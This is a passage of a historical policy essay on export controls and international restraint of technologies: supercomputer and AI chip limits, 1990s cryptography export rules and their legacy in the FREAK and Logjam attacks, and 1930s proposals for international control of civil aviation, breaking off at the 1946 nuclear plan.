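| March 2002 | Multilateral control list | 6,500 | 28,000 |
| December 2003 | Multilateral control list | 28,000 | 190,000 |

The figures for the 1990s come from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) and its 1999 rule. Those for October 2000 come from the Federal Register (2000), when officials said that computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS were so widely available that this was "a realistic and enforceable control level". In January 2001 President Clinton revised the computer limits for the sixth time, letting exporters sell machines of up to 85,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries without a licence (Bureau of Export Administration, *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001*, 2001). The *High Performance Computer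 Update* (2003), published by the same office after it was renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, lists the 2002 change and announces the final change.

Ordinary computers were catching up with the export limits. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, four to eight times as fast as a machine that had counted as a supercomputer ten years earlier. Buyers could also link many ordinary computers into a cluster, so a limit on single machines did not reliably limit their total computing power. The threshold for multilateral controls rose from 260 MTOPS in early 1994 to 190,000 at the end of 2003, doubling about once a year.

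Raising a limit does not by itself mean that the control has failed. Suppose the best machines run at speed F, the export limit is L, and speeds double every d years. A country that can only buy machines at the limit is then

d × log₂(F/L)

years behind. If the best machine is 16 times as fast as the limit and speeds double every year, the lag is four years. It stays at four years if governments raise L as fast as F grows. A panel of the National Academies recommended something similar, with thresholds that would follow advances in computing, and opposed removing all controls on supercomputers. The lag disappears, however, if the buyer can build clusters or find a supplier outside the group.

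The military value of such a lag depended on the weapon. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that engineers designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, and that many experts thought commercial computers were good enough to design nuclear weapons. Faster machines helped countries develop more sophisticated warheads, but simulating explosions also required secret data from real tests.

CoCom lasted 45 years, although in theory denial controls are as hard to sustain as cartels. Some companies cheated, including Toshiba Machine of Japan, which in the early 1980s secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Supercomputers were easier to control because the United States and Japan dominated production and could agree on the threshold between themselves. Even so, the United States was still pressing for 2,000 MTOPS when the two countries agreed on 1,500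 in 1994.

### Controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for such chips and controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded most of it in November 2026.

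The same November 2026 regulation addressed a gap in the controls. A Chinese company that could not import the chips could still rent time on them in a data centre abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, would reach that level.

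The regulation counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the work among several sites. Data centres that already provide this much power to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where US officials see a risk of diversion. Sales to qualifying American companies in those countries are exempt.

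On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

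The American controls appear to slow Chinese companies without stopping them. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres. This is a company's forecast rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the chips matter a great deal. Moonshot was still relying on American chips four years after the controls began, which suggests that the earlier controls left large gaps. China still makes the best models with downloadable weights, and these are only some months behind the strongest American models. Nobody can observe how far ahead Chinese companies would be without the controls, so the size of the delay is uncertain.

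AI chips may be easier to control than personal computers were, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers. Some people see chips as a way to verify a future agreement for the same reason. But any performance threshold will become outdated, as CoCom's did, unless governments keep revising it.

Neither the American nor the Chinese controls limit AI at home, so they are not mutual restraint. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) commits the United States to promoting "the global adoption of American technology" while keeping sensitive technology from its adversaries. American companies may still buy as many chips as they can, and China's draft still lets Chinese companies develop and use all 23 technologies at home.

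Even with perfect enforcement on both sides, each country would therefore still develop AI as fast as its own resources allowed. Such enforcement might even make a later agreement harder to reach, because a country without access to foreign chips has more reason to build its own chip industry and would then have more to lose from a limit.

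## Cryptography: export controls and their retreat in the 1990s

Encryption, the central technique of cryptography, scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It is not on Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list of general-purpose technologies, but online trade depends on it. Encryption software is harder to stop at a border than a crate of chips because it can leave a country as a file. For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies controlled encryption exports as strictly as weapons exports. Between 1992 and 2002, the United States dropped many of these controls and simplified the rest.

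### Why the rules counted bits

A key is a number, and a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. An attacker who knows the scrambling method but not the key can try every possible key, which is called a brute-force search. Each added bit doubles the number of keys to try.

*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) estimates that a personal computer in 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month. The last column of the table applies that speed to longer keys.

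| Key length | Possible keys | Work compared with 40 bits | Time at the 1992 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 | 1 month |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 65,536 times | 5,500 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 17 million times | 1.4 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3 × 10²⁶ times | 2.6 × 10²⁵ years |

Lengthening a key from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the work of trying every key by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Going from 56 to 128 bits multiplies it by 2⁷², about 5 × 10²¹. Doubling a computer's speed offsets only one extra bit. Specialised hardware could still break 56-bit encryption. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

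Officials used key length to separate civilian from military encryption, but a bank moving a billion dollars needs the same protection as a general sending a secret order. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, encryption has very low distinguishability.

Key length is also only a rough measure of strength. Shehadeh (1999), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement and Encryption Exports*, mentions that Berkeley students were able to break the Netscape browser's encryption because its keys were not random enough. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret key over an open line, needs much longer keys because attackers have faster methods than trying every key. Diffie and Landau equate the strength of a 64-bit secret key with that of a public key of about 650 bits.

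### Export rules that weakened products at home

After the Second World War, almost all buyers of encryption equipment were governments and armed forces, so classifying it as a munition did little harm to American business. That changed in the 1970s, when academics developed public-key cryptography and the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an encryption method with a 56-bit key, based on work at IBM, in 1977. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal restraints on research and publication, but a committee of the American Council on Education proposed only that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers.

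According to Diffie and Landau, nobody seriously tried to get Congress to regulate the use of encryption inside the United States. Export rules had much of the same effect. A munitions licence covered a particular product and customer, and approval could take months. But software companies that sold through resellers often didn't know who their final customers were.

The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could have built a version with stronger encryption for customers at home, but two versions cost more and had to work together, and foreign buyers would see that they were getting the worse one. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption everywhere. The export controls were aimed at foreigners but also limited what Americans could buy, and in this respect they went further than today's chip controls.

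In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on faster approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Keys of that length protected data for a month, which was too short for business plans or personnel files. The agreement also posed a problem for the NSA, because even weak encryption would hamper its interception if enough people used it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. If only a few messages are encrypted, they stand out, but if many are, the agency can't store them all.

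### PGP, Bernstein and the Clipper chip

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, and the case ended in 1996 without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government did not challenge the book but continued to claim control over source code in electronic form.

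Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged that distinction in court. He wanted to publish the code for his encryption method online and argued that requiring a licence violated his right to free speech. A district court agreed with him in 1996, and so did an appeals panel in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but the hearing never took place. After the export rules changed, the court declared the case moot at the government's request, so it left no binding appeals ruling.

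The government also tried to promote strong encryption that it could still decrypt. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which used 80-bit keys. Federal agencies would hold each chip's key in two parts and release them to investigators with legal authority. The government adopted the system as a standard in 1994, but few people bought it. Foreign customers had reason to avoid a product whose keys the US government held.

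In 1996 most encryption exports moved from the State Department's munitions rules to the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods. That autumn the government offered to let companies export DES products quite freely for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", another way for investigators to obtain keys. It dropped the condition in September 1998 and relaxed the rules for keys of up to 56 bits, but by then customers around the world wanted 128-bit keys.

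A National Research Council study requested by Congress had already recommended looser export controls in 1996. It concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Thirteen of the 16 experts on the study's panel received security clearances. Many were former officials, so critics of the government had expected the panel to support the existing policy.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement and its 1998 revision

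The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom in 1996. Its 33 founding members included Russia and several of the Soviet Union's former allies. It now has 42 members, not including China. They agree by consensus on a list of munitions and a list of dual-use goods. The arrangement is not legally binding, so each member puts the lists into its own law.

Each member also decides for itself whether to approve a sale, a principle known as national discretion. Under CoCom one ally could block another's sale to the Soviet bloc, but no Wassenaar member has that power. Members instead tell one another about licences they have refused, in batches every six months for ordinary dual-use goods and individually within 60 days for more sensitive ones, according to the OECD's *Inventory of Controls on Cryptography Technologies* (1998).

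National discretion led to very different encryption rules. CoCom had exempted mass-market software from export controls in 1991, and Wassenaar kept the exemption in its General Software Note. The United States still controlled its own companies' exports of mass-market encryption, and the OECD found that some other countries applied the note only partly or not at all. Most OECD countries did not restrict the domestic use of encryption. France did, but it relaxed its rules in 1999.

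Wassenaar members revised the encryption rules in December 1998. The table shows the main changes to the common list.

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of up to 56 bits | Controlled, with exceptions | Free |
| Mass-market software above 64 bits | Exempt | Controlled |
| Mass-market hardware of up to 64 bits | Controlled | Free |
| Software in the public domain | Exempt | Exempt |

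The German and US governments described the revision in opposite ways. The German economics ministry called it a loosening in a press release, which Möller translated for a cryptography mailing list (*German government press release on Wassenaar*, 1998). The US Commerce Department stressed that the revision had closed "loopholes" for mass-market software (Bureau of Export Administration, *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, 2001). Both were accurate, but for different products. Hans-Christian Ströbele, a Green member of the German parliament, complained that his government had given in to American pressure.

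The two accounts also differ on the lower threshold. According to the German release, controls began at 56 bits, which would have included DES, while the American report says that products of 56 bits or less were free of controls. The American account is probably right, because the Commerce Department's rules, which put the agreement into US law, also freed certain products "up to and including" 56 bits.

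Some states had asked for special treatment for products with key recovery, but the others refused. The 64-bit limit on mass-market products would lapse after two years unless every member agreed to renew it, so a single opponent could end the control. Normally, consensus lets a single supporter keep an existing control in place.

### What the United States freed and what it kept

On 16 September 1999, Vice President Al Gore announced that the United States would largely abandon key length as a test for exports. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January 2000 and let companies sell encryption of any key length to private customers in most of the world after submitting the product for a technical review. If they heard nothing, they could generally start selling after 30 days. They could also sell "retail" products, meaning those that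 were widely sold and hard for the buyer to modify, to foreign governments.

People could post open-source encryption code online without a review if they told the bureau where to find it. Other encryption sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, as did services that telecom companies provided specifically to governments. The restrictions on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria stayed in place. High-end network equipment did not count as retail because, according to Diffie and Landau, national communication systems were the main target of American interception.

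In 2002, after a change to the Wassenaar list, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the licence requirement for exporting mass-market products with keys above 64 bits to most destinations. The products still had to go through a 30-day review first.

Governments narrowed and simplified encryption controls rather than abolishing them, though people often describe these changes as the end of the controls. Encryption is still on the Wassenaar list, and US exporters still have to check which rules apply to their products. In the 2000 fiscal year, the Commerce Department processed 1,094 licence applications for encryption and refused only nine. The rules may have had more effect than that low figure suggests, because companies could avoid refusal by weakening a product or not applying. The reviews also gave the government an early look at what companies planned to sell.

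### Why the United States gave way

Shehadeh cites a June 1999 survey that found 149 more foreign encryption products than in December 1997. But President Clinton had already declared, in his 1996 order moving encryption export controls to the Commerce Department, that exports could do harm even if buyers could get comparable products elsewhere. The order also freed officials from the usual duty to consider foreign supply.

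Foreign competition had a clearer effect in 2000. In June the European Union announced that it would end controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners, and on 17 July the United States announced similar rules. In its January rule, the United States had already promised to protect American exporters if Europe took this step.

The internet made copying free, as the spread of PGP had shown, and the Bureau of Export Administration admitted that controls on open-source encryption were harder to enforce than controls on proprietary products. A determined spy or criminal could therefore get strong encryption. But most people used whatever came with their browser or operating system, and the large companies that made these products obeyed the rules, so the controls could still help the NSA intercept ordinary traffic.

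The Bernstein case probably affected how the government treated source code, because it risked losing in the Supreme Court. But a ruling on a researcher's right to publish would not have required the government to let companies sell finished products abroad.

Business demand explains the timing better. Online trade needed strong encryption, and in 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed five House committees. It was heading for a vote by the full House when Gore made his announcement. Diffie and Landau add that he was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley. By changing the regulations itself, the administration avoided a law that would have taken the decision away from it.

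Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, an American computer company with an interest in freer exports, but the sequence of events supports their account. They also point to changes inside the government. The armed forces wanted to buy cheaper commercial products, but export rules had kept the encryption in those products weak. As officials increasingly defended the controls as a tool for police, their proposals became less useful to intelligence agencies, which then pushed less hard for them.

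Online trade raised the civilian benefit that a country loses through restraint (b in the earlier payoff tables). The United States bore much of this loss because its companies dominated the software market. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but he found no support from the Bush administration or other members of Congress and dropped the idea within weeks.

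### The weak ciphers that stayed in use

The old export rules left security holes that lasted long after 2000. In the 1990s, software makers built "export" modes with weak keys into the protocol that protects web connections. Many servers kept supporting these modes, though hardly anyone needed them.

Researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK in March 2015. When a browser contacts a website, the two first agree on which encryption to use. An attacker on the network could alter the browser's opening message so that the server offered a 512-bit export key. Because of a bug, several major browsers accepted this weak key, which they had not requested. The attacker could compute the server's private key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing, and then read or change the traffic. Many servers used the same export key for long periods, so breaking one key exposed many connections.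 The NSA's public website was among those at risk.

Logjam, which researchers disclosed two months later, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. It attacked Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which both sides derive a secret using a large prime number. Many servers shared the same 512-bit prime. After about a week of preparation for that prime, an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

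Software makers fixed both problems, and nobody knows how often attackers had used them. Software maintainers are partly to blame for not removing the export modes sooner. Even so, a restriction aimed at foreigners in the 1990s left Americans exposed in 2015, a harm that would not have appeared in an estimate of lost sales.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013 Wassenaar members added spyware tools to the dual-use list, after reports that repressive governments were using European companies' products against dissidents. The members defined "intrusion software" as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections in order to extract data or change how programs run. The controls covered the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing it. They did not cover the software itself, which would have included malware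 on a traveller's infected laptop.

Security researchers objected to the control on knowledge. To prove that a program has a flaw, a researcher often has to show how to exploit it, and explaining this to a foreign software company might have required a licence. The Commerce Department proposed a broad version of the rule in May 2015 and withdrew it after hundreds of critical comments. The United States then asked the other Wassenaar members to reconsider. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, and the United States issued a narrower rule in 2021.

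On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they would not publish their methods. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose, but no international rule required them to keep the methods secret.

### Wassenaar under a Russian veto

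Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used the consensus rule to block updates to the Wassenaar lists. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions in 2025, though members still made smaller changes. These included revised entries on lasers and parachutes and the removal of some temperature sensors, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Russia also blocks new members, according to a Montenegrin government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The other members can't easily expel Russia because it would have to vote for its own removal (WorldECR, 2024).

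Other members have therefore introduced controls without waiting for Russia. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden as countries that adopted national lists covering certain emerging technologies. The European Union added blocked items to its list in 2025. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a further update covering some advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

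These controls can work without Russia's consent if the countries that adopt them make most of the goods. But national lists can differ in wording and coverage, so a buyer can look for the most permissive supplier.

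## Aviation: the failed plans for international ownership

The aeroplane is on Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list of general-purpose technologies. In February 1932 France formally proposed that states and their citizens give up large airliners and leave them to an international service under the League of Nations. The plan would have restricted the technology itself, because it would have limited what even the leading powers could possess. Governments debated the idea at Geneva for about two years, and Australia and New Zealand revived it in 1944, but it never became part of a treaty.

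### From airliner to bomber

Many people in Britain between the wars feared a "knock-out blow", a sudden air attack on cities that would force the government to surrender within days or weeks. In *World police for world peace*, Holman (2010) attributes the spread of this idea to 1922 newspaper articles by P.R.C. Groves, a former British air representative at Geneva. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". In the same speech he spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing all air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

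The two proposals went together because an airline's larger planes could carry bombs. French officials wrote in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) that putting weapons on a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. Airliners mattered more the further states disarmed. For example, if two countries each have 500 bombers and one also has 100 airliners that can each do half the work of a bomber, that country has a 10% advantage. If both countries scrap their bombers, it has the equivalent of 50 bombers and its rival has none.

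Philip Noel Baker, a British disarmament campaigner, accepted that converted airliners would be much less effective than purpose-built warplanes. In 1934 he proposed that states disband their air forces and give the League of Nations about 1,000 fighters, which would only have to defeat converted airliners. He put the cost at no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what European countries were spending on their air forces.

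The fear that civil aircraft would be converted to military use was reasonable, since the two kinds of aircraft were hard to tell apart at the time. Germany used Junkers 52 transports as bombers in the Spanish Civil War, and in 1936 it showed the Heinkel 111 bomber to the public as an airliner.

### Balloons in 1899, Germany after 1919

The earliest international limit on air war came before the aeroplane, at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where states agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The ban lasted only five years, at the suggestion of the American delegate William Crozier, who thought balloons were too inaccurate to be useful weapons but might improve enough to shorten wars. States renewed the ban in 1907, but France, Germany, Russia and Japan did not sign. It applied only if every country in a war had accepted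 it, so it had no force in the First World War. The ban prohibited only one narrow use of aircraft and required states to give up almost nothing in 1899, and the main military powers lost interest in it as aircraft improved.

Italy dropped bombs from aeroplanes in Libya in 1911. In early 1912, about 200 British public figures, including Thomas Hardy, Arthur Conan Doyle and H.G. Wells, signed a petition against air warfare. According to Airminded's *Ban the airship* (2010), *Flight* magazine replied with a story about wise elders who begged the inventor of the stone axe to destroy his weapon.

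After the war the Allies imposed much stricter limits on Germany. The Treaty of Versailles forbade it to have an air force and barred it from making or importing aircraft for six months, a ban the Allies extended until 1922. They then let Germany build civil aircraft, but capped their speed at about 170 kilometres an hour, their altitude at 4,000 metres and their load at 600 kilograms, so that the aircraft would make poor bombers.

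German companies got round the rules by moving work abroad. Junkers built aircraft in the Soviet Union and Sweden, and Dornier built them in Italy. Many of Europe's air routes also crossed Germany, so it could obstruct foreign airlines in return. The Allies dropped the performance limits in 1926, while Germany was secretly training military pilots in the Soviet Union. Germany announced its new air force in 1935.

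These rules show that governments could write technical limits for a whole civil industry, but the restraint was not mutual because the victors did not accept the same limits.

### The French plan of 1932

The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. The French war minister, André Tardieu, presented his plan within days, before the general debate began. The League of Nations' *Proposals of the French Delegation* (1932) divided aircraft by unladen weight and left the figures for negotiation.

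| Aircraft | Who could have them |
|---|---|
| Light civil aircraft | Anyone |
| Heavy civil aircraft | Only an international service under the League |
| Light military aircraft | National air forces |
| Medium military aircraft | National air forces that promised to lend them to the League against an aggressor |
| Heavy bombers | Only a League air force |

The League would have had a permanent right to requisition the international airliners. A country that suffered illegal bombing could have immediately used all its own aircraft, including those it had promised to the League.

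French officials explained in April how the civil air service would work. International Air Transport Unions would own the aircraft and choose the routes, and every European state would belong to the same Union. International companies would fly the aircraft with pilots from the member states, and the Unions would divide orders for new aircraft among national industries. The officials expected this to reduce wasteful competition and government subsidies. They admitted that a weight limit might not be enough to prevent military use and that states might also have to limit engine power.

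The plan limited who could own large aircraft but not how much people could fly, so in theory civil aviation would lose little. Politically, the plan was much more demanding. France also wanted compulsory arbitration of disputes, an agreed definition of an aggressor and a League with executive authority, and nothing would take effect until every party had ratified the final convention.

Holman finds that the idea had supporters in all of Britain's main parties, and Labour's 1935 manifesto called for abolishing national air forces, controlling civil aviation and creating an international air police. One British committee designed a corporation called World Airways, which would own all the world's aircraft and aerodromes and sell shares through post offices. It could not insure its property against war, so ordinary shareholders would lose money if a war broke out anywhere.

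Opponents of the plans gave several reasons. The Conservative MP Harold Balfour did not want Britain to give up its right to develop aviation for its own needs. J.M. Spaight, an Air Ministry official, doubted that any nation would let the League decide questions of war and peace. The pacifist Helena Swanwick feared that a threatened country would attack before the League could act against it.

### What the other powers would accept

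In July 1932 the conference resolved to ban air attacks on civilians. It also supported ending all aerial bombing, provided states could agree on how to enforce the ban. Reviewing progress that October, Salvador de Madariaga of Spain noted in his *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (1932) that the conference's air experts had failed to agree on which aircraft were offensive weapons.

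In March 1933 Britain offered a full draft treaty, which the League of Nations published as *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933). It would have limited Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States to 500 military aeroplanes each, plus a reserve of up to a quarter as many. Most could weigh no more than three tons unladen. A permanent commission would have worked out how to abolish military aircraft altogether, which depended on effective supervision of civil flying. In the meantime, League inspectors could have examined any civil aircraft for features that would make it easier to arm.

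Britain proposed supervision or control rather than international ownership. Anthony Eden, then a government minister, confirmed that the British proposals were "not internationalisation" (Hansard, 1935). Britain also wanted to keep bombing "for police purposes in certain outlying regions", as the Royal Air Force was doing in Iraq and on India's north-western frontier. According to the newspaper report *War from Air*, this exception drew strong objections in the May 1933 debate, including a sarcastic question about why only remote regions should enjoy this fruit of civilisation.

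The United States rejected international control of its civil aviation. Its delegate, Hugh Gibson, said that the country's geography made such control "neither feasible nor desirable", according to the Evening Post's *British Proposal* (1933). In April 1933 the United States, Canada, Japan and Argentina jointly declared that international control was unacceptable outside Europe.

American airlines were still small. The League of Nations' *Collection of Replies to the Questionnaires* (1932) shows that they carried 522,345 passengers in 1931, and that only about one in eight of the licensed aeroplanes the government had classified by type was a closed-cabin landplane with at least five seats. Existing civilian benefits therefore can't explain much of the refusal. The United States had little reason to fear a knock-out blow from a neighbour's airliners, and it had a growing industry to protect.

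Germany demanded equal rights with the other powers. But the British draft barred states that had no military aeroplanes at the start of 1933 from acquiring any while the limits lasted, normally five years. The ban covered Germany, which officially had none. In a revised plan published by the League of Nations (1932), France called any solution that involved German rearmament unacceptable. Germany left the conference in October 1933.

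The foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, described the deadlock over aviation in Hansard (1934). He knew of no government that had explicitly opposed abolishing military aircraft, but most agreed that abolition would not work without a way to stop the misuse of civil aircraft. Nobody had produced a practical scheme for that. By then the conference had effectively ended.

### Chicago, 1944

The Second World War revived interest in international control. When 52 states met in Chicago in November 1944 to plan post-war civil aviation, Australia and New Zealand proposed a world authority that would run the main international routes and own the aircraft used on them. Each country would still run its domestic services.

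Britain wanted airlines to be under national ownership, with an international body regulating routes and fares. The United States had by far the most transport aircraft and wanted its airlines to compete freely. Commercial interests shaped both positions. Waqar Zaidi's history *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021) finds that British plans for a strong international organisation were also meant to stop American airlines from spreading around the world.

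*Control of Civil Aviation* (1944), an editorial in New Zealand's *Southland Times*, acknowledged that Australia and New Zealand were weak in air power and had the most to gain from central control. It also noted that the Soviet Union was absent. The proposal failed because it needed the countries with strong airlines to take part, and they had little reason to give those airlines up.

Delegates instead agreed on the Chicago Convention, which still governs civil aviation. It gives each state "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. The Paris Convention had already established this principle in 1919, as the Centre for Aviation's *Aviation returns to the 1930s* notes. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets common standards on matters such as airworthiness and pilots' licences, and a state that departs from them must notify the organisation.

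A scheduled airline needs permission to fly into or over another country. A separate agreement lets airlines of its member states fly over one another's territory and land to refuel. Delegates could not agree on a general right to carry passengers between countries, so governments negotiate that right with one another. Britain and the United States signed the leading early agreement of this kind in Bermuda in 1946.

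These are mostly compatibility rules, which leave the most valuable commercial rights to negotiation. States also promise not to use civil aviation for purposes contrary to the convention, but no inspectors check whether their airliners have been fitted to carry bombs. The convention allows countries to own airlines jointly, as Denmark, Norway and Sweden have done with Scandinavian Airlines.

### Did the plans ever have a chance?

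Zaidi (2021), in *Technological Internationalism*, argues that the schemes were serious proposals for world peace, though they now sound like science fiction. *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021), a chapter of his book, adds that the British versions grew out of national enthusiasm for aviation as well as fear of bombing. The idea also influenced the United Nations Charter of 1945. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, reports that the Soviet delegation raised the possibility of an international air force in 1944. The Charter asks members to keep air force units ready for joint action, but states have never concluded the agreements needed to supply them.

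Other evidence suggests governments were less committed than their proposals implied. According to *France and the World Disarmament Conference*, French archives support the charge that the people who devised Tardieu's plan "did not mean to disarm at all". George Orwell wrote in 1941 that none of the five great military powers would think of submitting to world control of the air.

Zaidi is right that international control of aviation was a serious political proposal. The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, told Parliament that his government had considered international control of civil aviation "in all its aspects" (Hansard, 1934). But a government can study a plan carefully, or even propose it, without being willing to accept it. A worldwide scheme had almost no chance once the United States and Japan refused.

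A scheme for Europe alone was more plausible, because the joint declaration of April 1933 did not rule it out. It would still have required France to accept German equality, Germany to accept inspection, and Britain to accept more than supervision. After Germany left the conference, the states that most feared German airliners could no longer expect a treaty to control those aircraft.

### Limits on warplanes alone

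After 1945 warplanes and airliners became easier to tell apart. Combat aircraft acquired radar, missiles and specialised airframes, while airliners were built around large pressurised cabins that left little room for bombs. The 1947 peace treaty with Italy already distinguished aircraft by design, forbidding the country to have any built mainly as bombers "with internal bomb-carrying facilities".

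The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact 6,800 combat aircraft each. Negotiators argued over which military trainers to count, but they could leave airliners out. American and Soviet strategic arms treaties also limited heavy bombers without restricting civil aviation.

Appearance explains this only in part, because airliners can still be converted for combat. The US Navy's P-8, which carries torpedoes and anti-ship missiles, is a modified Boeing 737. But the later treaties left thousands of combat aircraft in service, so a few armed airliners would have added little to either side's strength. The planners of the 1930s had a harder problem because they hoped to abolish air forces.

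## Nuclear energy: expected to be general-purpose, and brought under inspection

In 1946, the United States proposed that an international body control the world's uranium and run its most dangerous nuclear plants. The plan failed, but most governments later agreed to let inspectors count the material in their civilian nuclear industries. They have never accepted similar inspections for electricity or computers. Nuclear energy is therefore the strongest apparent exception to the historical claim. Whether it is a real exception depends on how general-purpose the technology was and what different states gave up.

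### What people expected

Nuclear reactors get their heat from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium would release as much energy as burning nearly 3,000 tonnes of coal, so people could easily imagine almost free power. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children could expect electricity "too cheap to meter". His defenders later said he meant fusion, the joining of light atoms. *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers and concludes that he meant fission.

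Power companies did not believe him. The president of one Ohio utility called the idea a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. If fuel were a fifth of the bill, customers would still have to pay the other four fifths for power stations, wires and staff even if fuel were free. Makhijani and Saleska (1996), in *The Nuclear Power Deception*, reviewed government and industry studies from the 1940s and 1950s and found none that expected cheap nuclear power soon. They are critics of the industry, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian also describes the technical assessments of the time as sober.

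Hopes for nuclear energy went beyond electricity. The US government spent about 15 years and $1 billion on a nuclear-powered bomber before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. It launched a nuclear merchant ship, the *Savannah*, in 1959, but the ship cost too much to run, and only three other countries built nuclear merchant ships. American engineers also wanted to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. They carried out 27 test explosions between 1961 and 1973, one of which left a crater about 100 metres deep in Nevada, but they never dug a canal.

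Nuclear power supplies about 9% of the world's electricity, down from about 17% in the mid-1990s. Reactors also drive submarines, some aircraft carriers and Russian icebreakers. Ruttan counts nuclear power as general-purpose, but he notes that American utilities saw a reactor as just another way to boil water, and that worries about safety, health and the environment stopped its expansion in the United States by the end of the 1970s. In *Will Government Programs Spur the Next Breakthrough?* (Issues in Science and Technology), he doubted that nuclear power or any other alternative would cut costs enough to make electricity a leading source of American growth again.

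### Why the planners of 1946 rejected inspection alone

The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. Their plan, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, appeared that March.

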